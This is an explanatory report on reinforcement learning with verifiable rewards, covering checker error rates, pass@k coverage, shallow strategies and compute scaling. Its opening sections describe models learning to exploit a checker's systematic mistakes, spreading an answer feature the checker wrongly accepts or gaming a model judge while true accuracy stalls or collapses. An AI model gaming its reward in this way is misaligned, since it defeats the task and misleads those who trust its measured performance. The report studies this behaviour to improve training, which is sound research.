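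### Mistakes that a model can learn to produce

A checker's systematic mistakes depend on some property of the answer besides whether it is right, such as its format. The model can learn to produce answers with or without that property, which changes the checker's error rates during training.

Suppose that the checker always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, that 1% of a model's wrong answers have it, and that the checker makes no other mistakes. J starts at 0.99. If a group of eight has one right answer, one wrong answer with the feature and six wrong answers without it, the first two both get an advantage of +1.73, and training makes both more probable. If the feature is easier to produce than a right answer, it can spread until nearly every answer has it. The false-positive rate then approaches 100% and J approaches zero, even though the checker hasn't changed. Training then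 stalls because all the answers earn the same reward.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of checker mistakes using sums of decimal numbers. The researchers knew every correct result, so they could track true accuracy separately from the reward. When the checker made a moderate number of random mistakes, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. The effects varied much more when the checker consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give figures for three runs: accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, stalled at 64.3% with one systematic mistake and fell to 0.6% with another.

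The outcome depended on how common the feature accepted by the checker was at first and whether it accompanied good reasoning. In the run that stalled, the model learned the feature but mostly kept reasoning correctly. In the run that collapsed, the feature came with a way of answering that was usually wrong, so training reinforced both.

A checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much its mistakes harmed training. In one comparison, a checker led to worse training than another even though it accepted only a subset of the wrong answers the other accepted. An audit before training can therefore show a low error rate for a checker that later fails.

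Systematic false negatives were less harmful, because the model could usually learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. Training recovered even when the checker rejected nearly all correct answers at first. But if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that subject.

When a perfect checker was used at every tenth training step, most runs that would have stalled were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

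The same pattern can appear with real checkers. Plesner and colleagues replaced their code tests with a judge, a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The score reached 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.900 with real tests. These were single runs, and they do not show exactly what the model had learned to exploit. Systematic mistakes do not always spread. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak code tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

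### How often real checkers are wrong

Programs that compare answers rarely accept a wrong one, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such programs accepted only 78% of right answers on a hard mathematics set and fewer than 60% in general science. Gupta and Joshi report another audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right.

Small details of a checker's software can make it reject correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in ways that could not change their meaning. The least tolerant checker accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most tolerant 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Xin chose the rewrites to expose faults,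 so the acceptance rates don't show how often the checkers reject a model's ordinary answers.

Model judges recognise more ways of writing an answer, but they often accept wrong answers. The table gives three measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected and one from *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). The first two checkers both judged answers to MATH-500 problems, and the others each judged a different set.

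| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comparison | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Symbolic checkers for counterexamples | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.95 |

The last row shows that a carefully designed checker can make few errors in either direction. The task was to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem, and one of the researchers judged 177 of the trained models' answers by hand. Two of the 101 acceptances and two of the 76 rejections were wrong. The sample is small, so the true error rates could be several times higher, but the researchers found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the programs.

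### Why mistakes matter most near expert level

Suppose a checker rejects 1% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.94. A model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The checker rejects 95 of the wrong answers and 99 of the 9,900 right ones, so more than half of its 194 rejections are mistaken. The table shows the same checker with models of different accuracy.

| True error rate | Rejections | Mistaken rejections | Share mistaken | Error rate according to the checker |
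|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,920 | 70 | 2% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 1,040 | 90 | 9% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 194 | 99 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | about 109 | about 100 | 91% | 1.1% |

J is the same in every row, so it does not show the problem. The checker still rejects a far larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so if its mistakes are random, training would move the model in the right direction on average. But when the checker rejects only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. At a true error rate of 1%, the rejected answer is right about half the time, so the model needs many more groups for these false penalties to average out.

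False negatives also become more harmful relative to false positives as the model improves. In the coding experiments with J at 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones because the model was usually wrong. But for a model that is right 95% of the time, the formula J/σ implies that rejecting 70% of right answers leaves less signal than accepting 70% of wrong ones.

Checkers may also reject more right answers as models improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that answer comparisons accepted only 92% of right answers from models trained for long reasoning, a smaller share than for weaker models. The stronger models solved harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to compare. If the checker in the example rejected 8% of right answers instead of 1%, the model with 100 errors would receive 792 mistaken rejections, or 89% of all its rejections. Gupta and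 Joshi report a similar weakness in model judges without an answer key, which rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest.

The cause of a false rejection determines whether the model has to become less accurate to avoid it. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, the model can change the format and keep the answer, but if the answer key is wrong, the model can earn the reward only by giving the key's wrong answer. If all 99 false rejections came from errors in the key, a model that learned to give the key's answers to those questions would acquire 99 new errors, about as many as it started with.

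Reviewing the rejections is practical at this level, since there are only 194. Experts could restore the 99 right answers and correct the key where necessary. Finding the five wrong answers that the checker accepted is much harder, because a reviewer would have to examine about 2,000 of the 9,806 accepted answers to find each one.

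## Where do gains stop when the checker is right?

Even a perfect checker can reward only the answers that a model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.008

or 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups carry no signal. If training returns to the problem 20 times, the chance of seeing any success is still only 15%.

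Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the general formula. If each of G answers is right with probability p, the chance that a group carries a signal is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where the last term removes the groups in which every answer is right.

Sampling more answers helps, but if a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with different numbers of sampled answers per problem. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 45.4% with 8 answers to 48.7% with 32, but fell to 45.1% with 64.

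A hint can reduce the number of answers a model must sample to find a correct one. If it raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct rises from 0.8% to 15%. Lee and colleagues added short hints such as "Pythagorean theorem", which another model wrote without having to solve the problem. They also trained the model to reproduce the successful answers without the hint. With 8 answers per problem, the model reached 48.9%, using about a fifth of the tokens that ordinary GRPO needed with 32.

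### Higher accuracy, narrower coverage

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more frequent. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images, measuring pass@k with many attempts per problem.

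The trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at pass@128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

An invented test shows how both can happen. Half of its problems are of type A and half of type B.

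| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied did not add new ways of reasoning. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers tested this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

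Training on one problem can make another harder. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a shift in the strategies a model prefers. A strategy that works on most training problems can crowd out one that a less common problem needs. On 240 questions, with up to 16 responses each, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics.

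The same shift can also widen coverage. After that training, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on the puzzle BoxNet, although it fell on AIME 2024. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Training may not have created those strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 1% of its responses has an 85% chance of being missing from a sample of 16.

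### Right answers by luck

Pass@k counts a right answer no matter how the model reached it. On AIME, a program that picked at random from the 1,000 possible answers would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%. Lucky guesses raise a base model's pass@k more than a trained model's, because the base model's answers vary more while the trained model keeps repeating the same one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and its reasoning was sound. Another model judged the reasoning several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

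Rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning because the answer check is also an imperfect check of the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with probability β, this check has J = α − β, and training favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β.

The results suggest that lucky guesses inflated the base model's coverage on AIME. Luck cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings, though, because the curves also crossed on code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues' judge had only eight billion parameters and was sometimes inconsistent, so the size of the gap they found is uncertain. The trained model's lead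 at 1,024 attempts also does not show that the base model would still fail with more.

### Reaching problems that the base model failed

Longer training gives rare successes more chances to appear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Its researchers reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. But they also used several techniques to keep training stable, so the result does not isolate the effect of longer training.

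Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one set of problems, the program had to accept a robot only if the coloured pattern on its tape contained a given sequence. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RLVR made no progress.

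The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training with partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. But when they used it as a warm-up before switching to a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

The size of the run helps explain the jump. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 answers each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 answers. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give the model about 35 successes to learn from.

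This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that RLVR can only improve accuracy on problems the base model already solves in a practical number of attempts. The model received no worked solutions from a teacher, but it needed partial credit, which tests provide for code but an answer key does not for mathematics. In experiments with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models also coped with harder and recombined problems but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

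Cai and colleagues used a teacher model instead. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems per round, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those solutions before applying GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than in the five base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, the trained model solved 226, or 42%.

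Some of those 226 could be due to chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second set of attempts by the same model would often include a success. The test conditions might explain part of the higher average, though chance does not. One of the base models, already trained for long reasoning, got only 15.2% of MATH-500 right on its first attempt, which suggests that many responses were cut short or badly formatted. One model's count of unsolved problems, 86, also conflicts with the paper's percentages, which imply 53. Leaving that model out lowers the 42% to 38%.

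The experiment shows that a few worked solutions can make RLVR useful on problems where it would otherwise have no signal. It does not show that reinforcement learning produced the missing ideas, since the teacher supplied some of them. The main comparison also does not include a model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning.

### Shallow rules and strategies that do not carry over

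A correct check of the final answer can still reward a poor method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two tasks. One was to schedule as many activities as possible without overlap. The other was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, skipping values where necessary. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606.

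At first, the reward checked only the number of activities or the length of the subsequence. Each problem had exactly one best selection, so the researchers could test separately whether the model had found it.

On scheduling, the base model almost always gave the right number at least once in 256 attempts, but it found the right schedule for only 14% of problems. Training raised that 14% to 64%, so a large part of the improvement was real. How the model found the schedules remained unclear. It often began by listing the activities by finishing time, the first step of the standard solution, but only about 2% of these lists were in the right order, even after further training that rewarded exact schedules.

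On the subsequence task, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a number for the subsequence's length. Its most common number was right more often than the base model's, but it remained poor at finding the subsequence itself. A statistical model could predict the trained model's answers fairly well from simple features of the list, such as how long it was, which Alam and Rastogi took as a sign that the model was using shallow rules. But correct answers depend on the same features, so a model that solved the problems properly would also be predictable. Stronger evidence is that the model could give the right length without finding the subsequence. When the reward required the exact subsequence, the share of problems on which the model's most common subsequence was right rose from about 8% to 42%.

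A model can also learn a sound method and then fail to use it on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function that changes strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output "23" could come from "23", "28", "73" or "78". Working backwards one digit at a time finds these inputs quickly, but trying every string becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

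After training, the model worked backwards in 85% of its responses to new functions of the kind it had trained on, and got about 90% right. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried strings until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose output differed in length from the input. The checker was correct, and the model had not learned a trick to satisfy it.

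Pang and Wang reduced the problem by giving half of the training problems only one possible input. These problems were not clearly harder and were less like the test problems, but working backwards solved them more reliably. The model then worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy improved substantially. The choice of training problems therefore affects which methods a model keeps, even when two sets of problems lead to similar training accuracy.

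### Returns to more computing power

If a model keeps training on a fixed set of problems, its accuracy eventually levels off. Khatri and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing used, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

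Suppose accuracy starts at 21%, the ceiling is 61%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and B is 2. Accuracy reaches 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 4,000 and 58.6% after 8,000. Doubling again to 16,000 adds less than two percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues estimated the 61% ceiling, give or take two points, for their best recipe with an eight-billion-parameter model. The other numbers in the example are invented. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set. In their longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000.

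The ceiling depended on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so rounding errors had caused part of the apparent limit on learning. A different update formula, longer responses, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Other changes, such as rescaling advantages differently, mostly affected how quickly accuracy approached it. These effects sometimes overlapped, since undoing a single improvement in the final recipe usually left the ceiling about the same.

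Cheng and colleagues compared this curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs and checked them against results up to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run that also included code levelled off. The simpler rule must eventually fail, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a short run may not show when. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

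The curve tracks average accuracy, so its ceiling is not a limit on coverage. A model could level off at 61% and still occasionally solve many of the problems it usually gets wrong.

### What the research proofs add

In 2026, AI systems solved problems far harder than those in the pass@k experiments, including proving VP ≠ VNP, so it is implausible that results from small models on contest problems set a general limit. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

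The proofs do not directly refute the narrower claim, because nobody has published how often the underlying base models would find the same proofs. Larger base models, teacher-written solutions or longer reasoning could also explain part of the success.

On long problems, the difference between a more frequent solution and a new one matters less. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Its chance of completing the proof is about 2 in 10⁴⁶, so no practical number of attempts would find it. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. Every step was already common in the base model's output, yet only the trained model can produce the whole proof in practice.

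A direct test would give a base model and its trained version the same research problems and computing budget, and use Lean to check their proofs, so that lucky final answers would not count. If the trained model succeeded where the base model failed, researchers could repeat the comparison on individual steps to see whether training had supplied a missing idea or made the model reliable enough to use ideas it already had.
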